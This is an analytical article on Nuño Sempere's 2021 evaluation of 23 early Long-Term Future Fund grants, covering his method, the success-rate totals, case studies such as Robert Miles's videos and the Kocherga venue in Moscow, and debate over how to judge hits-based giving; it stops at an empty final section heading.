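# Nuño Sempere's 2021 scoring of early Long-Term Future Fund grants

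## The fund and the grants that were scored

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Nuño Sempere, 2021) reviews how 23 grants, worth $803,650 in all, from two early rounds of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) turned out. Sempere rated 11 as successful as expected or better and six as falling short, and he found too little information to judge the other six.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a pool of donations that paid for work on global catastrophic risks, especially risks from AI. It was part of EA Funds, a service for donors in effective altruism (EA). EA is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with limited resources. A few appointed managers decided where the fund's money went. In 2018 and 2019 their decisions were formally recommendations, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that ran EA Funds, checked each one against its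 legal and charitable obligations before paying. A successor replaced the fund in 2026.

### From one manager to a committee

At first Nick Beckstead alone chose the grants. He made few of them and explained them briefly, and by mid-2018 some people in the movement had lost patience. A complaint posted that July, *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* (2018), recounts an enquiry to CEA in April. CEA replied that neither of Beckstead's two funds had made a grant since January, and that it was planning more grants and more updates, probably before July. By 22 July the complainant had seen no new grants or updates.

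Beckstead's last round followed within weeks. Beckstead (2018), in *July 2018*, recommended about $917,000 from the LTFF, all of it to four established organisations:

- $488,994 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend;
- $174,021 to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches workshops on reasoning;
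- $162,537 to CEA itself;
- $91,450 to the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

A single write-up covered these grants and those of a second fund. Critics thought the reasons it gave were perfunctory. Their more basic objection was that Open Philanthropy, a far larger grantmaker, could have paid for most of these grants, whereas many donors had wanted the fund to find newer and smaller projects.

A committee of five took over later in 2018. *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* lists the entrepreneur Matt Fallshaw as chair, with Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu as members and Beckstead as an adviser. They were unpaid and held other jobs. Habryka, who worked on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, wrote more than any other member. Sempere said the fund under this team felt like "a different, more active beast", with more grants, more speculative ones and fuller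 explanations.

Fallshaw stepped down in mid-2019 and Wage became chair, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019). In March 2021, Jonas_ and SamDeere announced a line-up of Asya Bergal, Habryka and Adam Gleave in *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* (2021). So when Sempere's scores appeared three months later, only one of the five people who had chosen the grants still worked on the fund. Readers pointed this out, and he accepted that it was unclear how far his results applied to the fund of 2021.

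### Two rounds, 28 recommendations

The November 2018 round was small and hurried. The managers wanted to finish before the end-of-year giving season, so they ran a very short application process, and more than 50 smaller projects applied anyway. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018), they reported that they would have been interested in giving such projects about $250,000. They lacked the time to evaluate many promising applications, however, and left part of the available money unspent. They made five grants worth $95,500. (The page's header gives four grantees, but the text lists five grants.)

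Some readers saw the new direction as overdue. One, replying to *November 2018* (Zhu, Toner and colleagues, 2018), the forum copy of the same report, estimated that small, new projects had more than $1 million in unmet funding needs. The reader argued that established medium-sized and large organisations had plenty of money, but that this was little guide to the prospects of a small project with no record.

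The April 2019 round was almost ten times larger. Applications had been open for about a month when a donation of roughly $715,000 arrived unexpectedly, and the managers reopened the form for two more weeks. From almost 100 applications they recommended 23 grants worth $923,150. As the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) records, the fund paid 21 of them, worth $875,150. Private donors paid for the remaining two:

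- $20,000 for a project on preventing burnout and raising productivity. The request did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals, and CEA considered a revised version to be outside the fund's historical scope.
- $28,000 to give medallists at two mathematics olympiads copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction that teaches scientific reasoning. A donor stepped in before CEA had made up its mind.

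Together the two rounds produced 28 recommendations worth $1,018,650. Sempere scored 23 grants from across both rounds and set the other five aside because of perceived conflicts of interest. The April 2019 round also had 23 recommendations, but they are not the same set.

Sorted by purpose, the recommendations look like this. The sorting is rough, since a few grants would fit in two rows.

| Kind of work | November 2018 | April 2019 | Both rounds |
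|---|---|---|---|
| Independent research and study | none | 9 grants, $270,000 | $270,000 |
| Forecasting | 1 grant, $20,000 | 3 grants, $167,000 | $187,000 |
| Events and training | 2 grants, $25,500 | 3 grants, $69,150 | $94,650 |
| Video | none | 1 grant, $39,000 | $39,000 |
| Community building | none | 4 grants, $128,000 | $128,000 |
| Organisations | 2 grants, $50,000 | 3 grants, $250,000 | $300,000 |

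The research grants went to individuals, mostly for work on AI safety. Three people received $30,000 each for what the managers called deconfusion research, which tries to give loose concepts in the field a firmer foundation. Zhu, who recommended all three, wrote that the directions looked promising, that he learned a lot from talking with the applicants, and that researchers at MIRI would assess the quality of the work. A doctoral student received $30,000 for a thesis on limiting an AI system's side effects. Other research grants provided $10,000 for a period of self-study and $50,000 towards a two-year postdoc at Harvard on the psychology of effective altruism.

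Among the forecasting grants, Metaculus, a public prediction platform, received $70,000 of the $150,000 it had asked for. A developer of forecasting software received $20,000 in November and $70,000 in April. Among the events, a summer school on AI safety received $21,000, a research camp $25,000, and a one-day biosecurity summit $26,250. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. The largest community grant, $50,000, went to Kocherga, a venue in Moscow that hosted events on rationality.

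CFAR's $150,000 was the largest grant in either round. MIRI received $90,000 across the two rounds, and Ought, a nonprofit trying out alignment ideas in practical applications, received $60,000. Organisations received 29% of the recommended money, compared with all of it in Beckstead's last round.

### Why the fund expected failures

The managers knew that some projects on a list like this would come to nothing. Their approach is called hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that are likely to fail in the hope that a few very large successes will make up for the rest. Venture capital works in a similar way.

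Suppose a funder makes 20 grants of $30,000 each, for a total of $600,000. Nineteen achieve nothing, and one does good worth 100 times its cost. Only 5% of the grants succeed, but together they produce $3 million of value, five times what the funder spent. A cautious funder who spends the same amount on 20 grants that each return 1.5 times their cost has no failures but produces only $900,000 of value, less than a third as much.

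The reasoning holds only if outcomes follow a heavy-tailed distribution, where a few cases account for most of the total value. In the April entry on MIRI, Habryka wrote that he expected the impact of causes, individuals and projects to be heavy-tailed, "probably log-normal". He reasoned that if the best projects are that much better than the rest, a funder should keep adding money to its best guesses even once they look well funded. But he also noted that it is hard to know in advance which projects belong in the tail, and that backing a broad range of groups is a useful way to find out. He ended up unsure, and recommended only $50,000 for MIRI, partly because its finances were already solid. The round as a whole leaned towards breadth, with 20 of its 23 grants at $50,000 or less.

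Partway through the April 2019 round, the managers also changed their voting procedure in a way that suits hits-based giving. Habryka described the change in replies under the forum version of *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019). The original scoring system favoured grants that everybody found vaguely good, even if nobody was excited about them. Under the new procedure, each manager could allocate 15% of the budget largely at their own discretion, subject to a veto from the others, and could propose uses for a further 45%. The team added up these proposals until the money ran out. The change had little effect, adding one grant to the list and removing another.

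The fund's tolerance for failure did not extend to projects that might do harm. Habryka repeatedly considered whether a project could make things worse, and he accepted thinner evidence where that seemed unlikely. He also wrote frankly about other doubts, but neither he nor his colleagues gave the grants numerical probabilities of success. Anyone who later wanted to know whether a project had done as well as expected would have to infer the expectation from their written comments.

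### The dispute over the April grants

The April announcement drew more than 180 comments on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Many readers praised its openness, including some who disagreed with particular grants. One found it more informative than a typical report from GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for publishing its reasoning.

Another reader tried to measure the improvement and counted 20 of the 23 recommendations, worth $673,150, as "counterfactually unique", meaning that neither individual donors nor large grantmakers would have found them without the fund. The figure shows how far the fund had moved from its earlier pattern, but the reader assumed these grants were unique and did not test it. Private donors paid for two of the 20, another EA fund shared the cost of the Harvard postdoc, and one forecasting project already had money from two other grantmakers.

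The sharpest objections concerned evidence. Effective altruism presents itself as a search for the best uses of money through careful analysis, and one commenter argued that a newcomer would find no such analysis in the case for the olympiad books. The commenter said riskier grants need stronger written reasoning because there is so little data to fall back on, and thought EA Funds could not be both the default recommendation for new donors and a vehicle for speculative bets. Habryka answered that grantmakers should fund whatever they believe is most effective, even where the evidence is hard to convey to outsiders, and should then work hard to explain themselves and look for counterarguments. The fund's page also listed a preference for established organisations as the first reason not to donate to it. That answers the charge of concealment fairly well, but outsiders still had no way to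 tell a good speculative grant from a bad one when it was made, which is a reason to check results afterwards.

Habryka had explained that he often turned down plans that seemed good because he did not have time to assess the applicant, and that this probably skewed the grants towards people the team already knew. Several other commenters found this troubling in a fund open to all. The April report disclosed close ties, including a shared house, a company that a manager and a grantee had founded together, and Habryka's technical status as an employee of one recipient organisation.

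In his defence, Habryka said that he had never interacted directly with about six of the 14 grantees he had written up, and that he relied on referrals and people's public writing as well as personal contact. He estimated that vetting strangers properly would take five to ten extra hours per applicant, or 250 to 500 hours for the round, and he expected the average grant made without such checks to do net harm. One critic replied that having two people work full time for a month was reasonable for distributing nearly $1 million. Habryka agreed that the field needed more people able to assess grants, but he doubted that other funders in the movement did better per dollar. Later in 2019, according to *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, CEA was drafting stricter rules on managers who recommended grants to their own or closely related organisations.

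Readers also argued about the comments themselves. Some feared that hostile scrutiny of every entry would lead future grantmakers to publish less, while another argued that people who direct a movement's money need as much criticism as they can get. Habryka said he was happy with the reception overall.

### The plan to review grants when people reapplied

One commenter asked whether the managers planned to follow up on the grants, and what success would look like for each. Habryka replied that he would like to follow up, but that the fund was mainly short of time and solid follow-ups would require continuous contact with grantees. He raised the possibility of a half-time employee to do them. Meanwhile, he would review a past grant when its recipient applied for another. He expected many to reapply, and thought he would review grants better when a real decision depended on it.

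The plan saved effort, but a grantee whose project failed, who left the field or who found money elsewhere had little reason to reapply. The reviews would therefore tend to miss the cases needed for a tally of failures. The April round had already suggested that a review on reapplication could be light. Recipients of four of the five November grants were on the list again about four months later. For one of them, Habryka mentioned positive testimonials from the event the fund had paid for. For Ought, the managers reprinted their November reasoning and added a point about diversifying its funders.

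Some grantees reported on their own initiative. The organisers of the biosecurity summit, for example, later published a retrospective and linked to it under the April announcement. But nobody had gone through the two rounds grant by grant, and Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor any of its large donors had done so. He started from the public write-ups and what he could find with a search engine.

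## How Sempere scored the grants and what he found

The idea came from Ozzie Gooen, a developer of forecasting software who wanted more evaluations of effective altruism projects. In his 2019 grant application to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), he had said he hoped to set up evaluation procedures for many projects, including his own. Sempere explained that the LTFF's grantees looked like good subjects because they had passed a fairly high bar and formed a clearly bounded set.

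### A brief search for each grantee

For each grantee, Sempere briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum and tried to judge from the results how the grant had gone. He consulted few other people, partly because doing so would have taken much more work and partly because he and Gooen wanted to know how much an outsider could find out unaided. He was aiming for roughly 80% of the value in 20% of the time.

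A desk search like this takes little effort and requires almost nothing from grantees, but it can only pick up work that an outsider can find and recognise as a result of the grant. The timing helped, since by June 2021 every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. But many had little presence online, so when Sempere found no output, he could not easily tell whether the grantee had produced nothing or had just not posted their work.

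Sempere recorded the evidence, his rating and his reasons for each grant in a private document. Some of the fund's managers at the time read it, and a few told him it was at least somewhat useful. He published only the totals and two sample assessments, to protect grantees.

Sempere rated the grants using five labels, from "more successful than expected" to "not successful", with a separate one for grants about which he had found very little. A reader asked whether "expected" referred to the fund's expectations when it made the grant, Sempere's own, or those one might have of longtermist donations in general. Sempere agreed that this was tricky. Ideally he would have measured every grant's value per dollar in a common unit, but he thought that impractical for projects in such different fields. Instead he judged each grant by whether it had achieved the purpose given in the fund's rationale,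 or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed.

By that standard, the labels show whether projects did what they were meant to do, not how much good they did. A workshop that took place as planned would probably get a better rating than a research project that delivered one of three promised results, even if that one result was far more important than the workshop.

The standard also depended on how much the fund had written. Habryka's entries were often several paragraphs long, but the entry for the biosecurity summit was two sentences long and didn't define success. Sempere had not seen the applications, only the short descriptions and the managers' reasons. He found some of those reasons opaque and thought the managers sometimes knew more than they chose to publish.

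### The totals

| Rating | Money | Share of money | Grants | Share of grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | $178,500 | 22% | 6 | 26% |
| As successful as expected | $147,250 | 18% | 5 | 22% |
| Not as successful as hoped for | $80,000 | 10% | 3 | 13% |
| Not successful | $110,000 | 14% | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | $287,900 | 36% | 6 | 26% |
| Total | $803,650 | | 23 | |

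If success means doing as well as expected or better, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) succeeded. They account for $325,750, or 41% of the money.

Both figures count the six grants with very little information as if they had not succeeded. Without those six, the success rate is 65% by number (11 of 17) and 63% by money. If all six had succeeded, the rate by number would be 74% (17 of 23). So even if Sempere rated every other grant correctly, the true rate could be anywhere from 48% to 74%. The rate by money is lower than the rate by number because the grants he could not judge were larger, on average, than the others.

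In his text, though, Sempere put the success rate at "30 to 40%", while the table gives 48% by number and 41% by money. He did not explain the difference. Readers who debated whether the fund had done well quoted his lower range, not the table.

The dollar totals also don't match. The 23 scored grants and the five he set aside equal the 28 recommendations in number, but their combined value is $998,650 ($803,650 plus $195,000), which is $20,000 less than the managers had recommended. Several recommendations were for exactly $20,000, so the size of the gap is not enough to identify its source. These are small discrepancies in a quick piece of work, but nobody can trace them without the private document.

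### Robert Miles's videos

One of the two published assessments concerns the $39,000 grant for Robert Miles's videos on AI alignment. When the fund made the grant, his videos averaged about 20,000 views. Sempere found that the nine videos Miles had made in the two years since averaged 107,000 views, for a total of about 963,000.

Sempere assumed that Miles had received one grant a year and put the cost at 7 cents a view. His figures actually work out to about 8 cents for two grants of $39,000, or 4 cents if only the first is counted. But according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020), the second grant, made that year, was $60,000. That brings the total to $99,000 and the cost to about 10 cents a view. This may be too high, since some of the second grant could have paid for later videos.

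Miles also received about $12,000 a year from Patreon supporters, and probably some advertising revenue. Sempere therefore noted that the fund's Shapley value, its fair share of the credit for a joint result, was lower than the simple division suggests. He added that even 30 cents a view would be fairly cheap. At that price the nine videos would have cost about $289,000, nearly three times what the fund had paid, so his arithmetic error does not affect the conclusion.

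It is less clear that views were the right measure. In his application, Miles said he wanted to show technically minded young people that AI safety was a real field full of hard problems, give others in the field explanations they could share, and push himself to read the research and eventually take part in it. Habryka liked that Miles was not just trying to reach the largest possible audience. Sempere wrote that the deciding question was probably whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some broader social change, which was still uncertain and hard to measure. He nevertheless rated the grant "more successful than expected", essentially because the audience had grown so much.

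Habryka had already written in the Long-Term Future Fund's report on the second grant that he would not be surprised if more than 15% of the people who had discovered AI alignment in the previous year had done so through Miles's channel. He also thought there was at least a 5% chance that growing the field at that time was harmful. But he had recommended both grants, and he gave no data for either number.

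Somewhat better evidence came four years after Sempere's post. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Austin (2025) tried to compare channels by viewing time per dollar. They estimated that people had watched Miles's videos for 31.6 million minutes over about ten years, at a total cost of $1 million, including roughly $300,000 from the LTFF. That works out to about 32 minutes per dollar, compared with the roughly eight minutes per dollar they estimated for paying YouTube to promote existing videos. Their inputs are rough, since they assumed that Miles's work cost $100,000 a year and that viewers watched a third of each video, and Miles had not yet replied to their request for data.

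Abramovitch and Austin's informal survey bears more directly on the question Sempere left open. They reported that about 50 people were asked, in various ways, about AI safety YouTubers, and that all mentioned Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. The owner of a rival channel objected that Miles came to mind first mainly because he was the earliest and one of the few to show his face on screen. That is a fair objection to using fame as a measure of quality, but it does not explain why three people credited his videos for their careers. Three new researchers would be a good return on $39,000, although nobody has established whether any of them found the field through the videos this grant paid for.

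### The community hub in Moscow

The other published assessment covers the $50,000 grant for Kocherga, an "anti-café" where visitors paid for their time and got events, tea and board games at no extra charge. Its organiser, Vyacheslav Matyukhin, opened it in 2015 and covered most of its early losses from his savings. In a 2018 report, *Rationalist community hub in Moscow 3 years retrospective*, he wrote that it was losing $1,000 to $3,000 a month and at times ran out of money.

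In April 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund described the Kocherga venue as financially self-sustaining, although the same entry quoted Matyukhin asking for help with expenses until it became profitable. Matyukhin also wanted to hire two people, improve the rationality workshops, build a website for organising private meetups and turn Kocherga into a model for local groups around the world. Habryka mainly hoped the grant would bring Russian talent and ideas into closer contact with the English-speaking community. He admitted that he knew of no major insights or unusually talented people from the group so far, and suspected that the language barrier was largely to blame.

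Sempere faced the same barrier, and this time he wrote to the organiser as well as doing a desk search. Matyukhin replied that the grant had kept Kocherga going until 2020, when it became financially independent. Since moving online, it had been running eight to 12 events a week, with about 100 to 120 registrations, and some paid training. Matyukhin had felt burnt out but was now more optimistic. Sempere concluded that the case for Kocherga's impact was much the same as three years earlier, and rated the grant "as successful as expected".

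Matyukhin's earlier figures make his account more credible. In 2018 Kocherga hosted 40 to 50 events a month, or about nine to 12 a week, so it had kept up its activity through the first year of the pandemic. However, the assessment does not fully test the grant's stated purpose, because it leaves out the two hires, the spread of the model to other cities and the flow of talent that Habryka had hoped for. Someone who gave those aims more weight could reasonably have chosen "not as successful as hoped for".

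Matyukhin later wrote in a LessWrong comment that Kocherga's physical space had closed during the pandemic and the project had continued online for two years. He left the country after the war in Ukraine began, and the project was mostly dead from then on. He then shut down the remaining chats and archived the website. Sempere could not have predicted this in June 2021, and it does not make his rating wrong. But the grant was supposed to help build a lasting institution, and two years after the grant was too soon to judge whether it had.

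These two cases were probably easier to assess than most, because Miles had a public audience that could be counted and Matyukhin answered questions. The largest group of recommendations, nine of the 28, was for independent research and study. Neither example shows how Sempere assessed a researcher who had published little and whom he did not contact.

### Patterns across the grants

Sempere made several separate observations but drew no overall conclusion. He thought that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better than others. That suggests a system in which people start work unpaid, show that they can do it and receive money later. He noted that such a system has drawbacks but didn't list them. An obvious one is that only people who can afford to work for free get to prove themselves.

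A collaborator who had read the private document saw the same pattern, and thought that having produced something valuable before mattered more than merely seeming prestigious. The finding is plausible and consistent with how employers and investors choose people. However, the method could explain part of the pattern, because people with a track record tend to have websites, publications and forum accounts, so a quick search is more likely to find their later work.

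In reply to a reader's questions, Sempere added some rough comparisons:

- Individuals did better than organisations, but there were few organisations to compare.
- Most individuals doing research had clear results to show. Those who did not seemed to have started with vaguer plans, although some people with vague plans also did well.
- Conferences and workshops generally delivered, which he put down to their more concrete plans.
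- Only one grant was for learning new skills, too few to say anything about that category.

Sempere himself raised the main objection to the point about vague plans, which is that he might have judged research to be poorly defined because he knew it had not worked out. Someone who did not know the results could have avoided this problem by rating the original applications. Events also succeed partly because of how success is defined. An event counts as a success once it has taken place, whereas a year of full-time research can still fail. This doesn't measure whether the participants later did anything useful, which is much harder to find out with a search engine.

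Sempere was at first inclined to treat an empty search as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found that several had led to work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to interpret. This is a good reason not to count the six grants with very little information as failures, and it makes 48% look more like a minimum than a best estimate. Those six may still have done worse than the others, since people with good results usually have more reason to publish them.

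### How far to trust the ratings

All the ratings were Sempere's own, and nobody else scored the same grants independently, so we don't know how often a second evaluator would have disagreed. The collaborator who read the private document found few surprises in it, and thought that any regular reader of LessWrong and the EA Forum could reach similar views by going down the list of grantees. This is mild support for the ratings at best, because grantees' reputations on those forums could have influenced both Sempere and the collaborator.

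In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Sempere later wrote that the review had contained two significant mistakes and about half a dozen minor ones "out of 24 grants", and gave this as a reason not to take his newer evaluations too seriously. (The published table has 23 grants, another small difference that he did not explain.) He did not say what the mistakes were or whether they had affected the totals. If the two significant mistakes were grants wrongly counted as successes, the correct number of successes would be nine instead of 11, and the rate 39% instead of 48%. If they were successes he had failed to count, the correct number would be 13 and the rate 57%. The six unknown grants add a larger uncertainty on top of this.

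He also had ties to the people he was evaluating. He set aside the five grants with perceived conflicts of interest, and he did not rate grants when people had given him personal information without expecting an evaluation. These were sensible precautions, but he did not name the five grants, so outsiders cannot check what he counted as a conflict.

Gooen, who suggested the project, had received $90,000 from the fund over the two rounds. By early 2021 he was also helping to choose its grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists him as one of three guest managers, who served temporarily under the regular team's supervision.

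The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) awarded Sempere himself $41,337 in its November 2020 round for a year of independent research, partly on forecasting with Gooen. That year probably included the months when he scored the fund's earlier grants. The award was public, but he did not mention it in his post.

The results do not look especially kind to the fund, although these ties gave Sempere some reason to be kind and he may have wanted its support again. He rated six grants as falling short, declined to give another six the benefit of the doubt, and described a success rate lower than his own table supports. Most of the managers who had chosen the grants had also left by then, so the current team had less at stake. Working in such a small community is more likely to affect the individual ratings, which outsiders cannot see, because an evaluator may know a grantee or know people who do.

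## What a success rate can say about a fund that takes risks

Sempere was partly disappointed by the success rate of 30 to 40%, but he thought it might also mean that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had taken the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. Readers of the forum version drew other conclusions from the same totals.

### Opposite conclusions from the same totals

One reader's immediate reaction, the opposite of Sempere's, was that the results looked so positive that the fund must be taking too little risk. The reader was not sure they would still think so after another hour of thought.

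Another reader saw no reason for disappointment. Excluding the six grants with very little information, this reader counted six grants that did better than expected, five that did as expected and six that did worse. These groups received 35%, 29% and 37% of the money, respectively. The reader concluded that the fund was well calibrated, meaning that its expectations were about right overall.

There is little evidence for that charitable reading. The usual test of calibration is whether things someone considers 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, but the managers had published no probabilities to test.

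A fund also shouldn't see an even split if outcomes are heavy-tailed and "expected" means the average. In an invented log-normal distribution where the best fifth of projects produce 80% of the value, the average value is about four times the median, and only one project in five beats the average. A manager who correctly expected the average value from every grant would be disappointed four times out of five. An even split makes more sense if the expectations were about typical results, such as whether a workshop would take place, which is closer to what Sempere judged.

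A third reader said the rate meant little to people who could not see which grants Sempere had classed as failures, and suggested scoring other funders the same way, such as the other EA Funds or Open Philanthropy. Without a comparison, the judgments "disappointing" and "too safe" both depend on what the reader already thought a good fund's record should look like.

### When failures count as good news

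Sempere found it odd to think better of a fund because more of its grants had failed, and he worked out when that would make sense. Suppose there are three kinds of grant: duds, which achieve nothing, sure things, which each do a little good, and golden tickets, which do an enormous amount. A funder who avoids the sure things will fund mostly duds and occasionally a golden ticket. If that mixture is worth much more on average than a sure thing, a run of failures is encouraging because it suggests the funder is choosing from the better mixture. The earlier example of 20 grants fits this pattern, since the risky projects returned five times their cost on average and the cautious ones only 1.5 times.

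Sempere doubted that real projects divide so neatly. For example, he expected the impact of GovAI, an organisation that studies the governance of AI, to follow a power law, in which small successes are common and larger ones are increasingly rare. Such an organisation should have some modest successes on the way to a big one. If it failed repeatedly, he would think less of it, and if it had some successes, he would raise his estimates of both its average result and how widely its results varied.

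Another reader asked why one success should affect the second estimate. Sempere answered that someone who has beaten Magnus Carlsen at chess could be a consistently excellent player or an erratic one who is brilliant on good days. Similarly, a successful grant could come from a funder who chooses reliably or from one who gambles and sometimes wins.

The reader who had thought the fund too cautious then offered a different argument, that managers may prefer projects that look typical or fairly safe and so screen out the unusual ones that could have become outliers. Every grant they make might then be better than the median application, while the whole set does worse than grants chosen by lottery. In the log-normal example above, a lottery would produce four times the median value on average. A fund whose grants were reliably worth three times the median, but which never picked an outlier,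 would do worse than the lottery. The reader thought it implausible that the LTFF was worse than a lottery, but by this argument a fund could have a high success rate and still select grants poorly.

To test this, an evaluator would need to know how large the successes were. The reader gave the example of an evaluator who expects the top fifth of grants to produce 80% of the value but finds that they produced only 50%. Outcomes might be less heavy-tailed than expected, or the selection process might be missing outliers. With so few grants, bad luck is also a serious possibility. In the log-normal example, the standard error of an average over 23 grants is about 83% of the true average, so even a perfect measurement of all 23 would be weak evidence about the process that chose them. The reader suggested that one response would be to spend less time evaluating borderline grants and more time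 increasing the number of good applications.

The same reader later conceded that the first reaction was probably a mistake, because the share of grants that beat or missed expectations has no straightforward implication in models like these. That seems right. Sempere noted that a fund whose grants all had easily checked output might well be missing outliers, but he thought the LTFF had moved only a little in that direction. He also found that 36% of the money went to grants with very little information online, so it is hard to argue that the managers chose only projects that outsiders could easily check.

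### How six unknown grants reverse the verdict

Suppose we ignore the size of successes and ask only whether the scores look like those of a cautious fund or a bold one. In this invented example, 80% of the cautious fund's grants succeed and 30% of the bold fund's do. We assume that the two kinds of fund are equally likely at the start and that one grant's success doesn't affect another's.

Each success is 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7, times as likely under the cautious fund. Each failure is 0.7 ÷ 0.2, or 3.5, times as likely under the bold one. To combine the evidence, we multiply these factors together. For 11 successes and 12 failures, the odds in favour of the bold fund are:

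(0.3 ÷ 0.8)¹¹ × (0.7 ÷ 0.2)¹² ≈ 70

This calculation treats all six grants with very little information as failures. If we leave them out, there are only six failures, and the odds become 26 to 1 in favour of the cautious fund. Other assumptions about the six give other answers:

| Treatment of the six unknown grants | Successes | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| All failed | 11 of 23 | 70 to 1 for the bold fund |
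| One succeeded | 12 of 23 | 7 to 1 for the bold fund |
| Two succeeded | 13 of 23 | roughly even |
| Three succeeded | 14 of 23 | 12 to 1 for the cautious fund |
| Left out | 11 of 17 | 26 to 1 for the cautious fund |
| All succeeded | 17 of 23 | about 9,500 to 1 for the cautious fund |

So the verdict reverses if two or three of the six unknown projects went well. Sempere found that several grantees with little online presence had produced work, which makes the first row hard to defend. But he did not say how many of these six had done so, and nobody can tell from the published totals which of the other rows is correct.

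Another reason the odds are so long is that the comparison allows only two kinds of fund. Out of 23 grants, the cautious fund would expect about 18 successes and the bold fund about seven. The actual count of eleven is not close to either, and a fund that succeeds about half the time would explain it better than both.

Even with a clear verdict, a donor would not know which fund to support, because the bold fund does more good per grant only if its average success is worth more than about 2.7 times the cautious fund's.

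### Why the labels cannot measure total value

One commenter pointed out that Sempere's table was consistent with a single grant having produced 99% of the impact. That would happen if 22 grants did one unit of good each and the remaining grant did 2,178. The commenter added that this grant could be one that Sempere rated "not as successful as hoped for", although the highest-impact grants were more likely to be in the top category.

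The labels compare each project with the hopes for that project, and those hopes varied. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), Habryka looked back at a November 2018 grant for an AI safety "unconference", an informal meeting of researchers. He had recommended it because he thought it would create a lot of value even if the organiser ran it only moderately well. A project like that could fall short of its plan and still be an excellent use of money.

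The lowest label, "not successful", similarly does not distinguish grants that achieved nothing from grants that did significant harm, although EA Funds' own guidance for donors treated these as separate risks. A single harmful grant could cancel out several modest successes, but it would lower the success rate no more than a harmless failure.

The rate also combines grants with different levels of risk. One of the fund's managers described its grants as a mixture of medium and high risk, and said the team was considering a separate fund for each. In another discussion, a commenter hoped that funders would label their hits-based grants in advance, so that nobody could decide afterward which failures to excuse. An evaluator could then check whether the risky grants had produced any hits and whether the safer ones had achieved their stated goals.

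Another reader wanted Sempere to add a category for grants that were "extremely more successful than expected", and thought all that mattered was whether any of the fund's grants belonged in it. Sempere agreed that he would have liked more categories, and said that ignoring total value was probably one of the things he liked less about his post. Habryka had estimated very roughly that the August 2019 round as a whole was 25% less cost-effective than the April one, but he made this forecast at the time of the grants and did not break it down by project.

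The reader who proposed the extra category suggested that Roam Research, which makes a note-taking app, might belong in it. The fund gave Roam $10,000 in August 2019 and, as Habryka (2019) reported, another $20,000 that November. Neither grant was in the two rounds that Sempere scored, so Roam's performance could not change the results for the 23 scored grants.

Roam gives some idea of how a possible outlier looks to a funder early on. Zhu, who recommended the first grant, had initially doubted that the app would ever have active users. He changed his mind partly because of the product's progress and partly because of conversations with its chief executive, a friend and former housemate. By November many researchers in the fund's priority areas were using Roam, and Habryka had received many positive testimonials. But he planned no further grants, mostly because Roam was well placed to raise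 money elsewhere.

The fund's best grants may have come from other rounds. In *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, a former manager named seven grantees that stood out as great. Only one of them, Robert Miles, was recommended in the two rounds Sempere examined.

### What two years could not reveal

A manager later said the fund's main role was to provide seed money for projects that larger funders would support once the projects were ready to grow. Much of the value of such a grant would appear only after the fund had stopped paying. Much happened later at Metaculus and Ought, two well-known grantees from these rounds, and it is hard to assign credit for it. Sempere did not publish a rating for either, and outsiders do not know whether he scored them or set them aside.

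Metaculus had been running since 2015. When it applied to the fund, it had about 10,000 registered users, who had made more than 120,000 predictions on over 1,000 questions. The applicants wanted to add features such as private groups and links between related questions, so that new information about one could update the forecasts for others. Habryka worried that nobody was working on Metaculus full time and that it was competing with the better-resourced Good Judgment Project. He hoped the $70,000 would help it hire someone who could devote themselves to the work.

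In September 2022, Metaculus (2022) announced that it had passed one million predictions on more than 6,000 questions, about eight times as many predictions as at the time of the application. By then, Open Philanthropy had given Metaculus $5.6 million, 80 times the 2019 grant.

Metaculus later found a use that was not among the goals the fund had quoted from its application. In February 2026, it introduced FutureEval, which brings together its work on AI forecasting, including contests between AI systems and professional forecasters. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance, compared with about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) cited the Metaculus Cup as part of the evidence that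 AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans. An evaluator in June 2021 could not have known that Metaculus would become a standard test of whether AI can match human forecasters.

Little of this growth can be credited to the LTFF with any confidence. Metaculus already had a working product and thousands of users, the grant was less than half of what it had asked for, and other people supplied most of the later money and all of the predictions. The fund might deserve a noticeable share of the credit if the $70,000 paid for a hire or a feature that persuaded Open Philanthropy to invest, but almost none if Metaculus would have found the same amount elsewhere a few months later. The size of a success becomes easier to see over time, but more funders and workers also contribute to it.

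The same problem is clearer with Ought, because the fund's managers explained how little they expected their money to matter. Ought later developed Elicit, an AI tool for finding and summarising research papers, which became a separate company. But when the Long-Term Future Fund gave Ought $10,000 in 2018, it said that Ought was short of suitable staff more than of money, and that the grant was partly meant to show other applicants what kind of organisation the fund liked to support. The fund gave another $50,000 in April 2019, partly to make Ought less dependent on the two sources that provided almost all its funding. Crediting the fund with Elicit would reward it for work that others had largely paid for. But an evaluator who checked only whether Ought had found more donors would miss Elicit altogether.

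## Later evaluations and the obstacles to doing more

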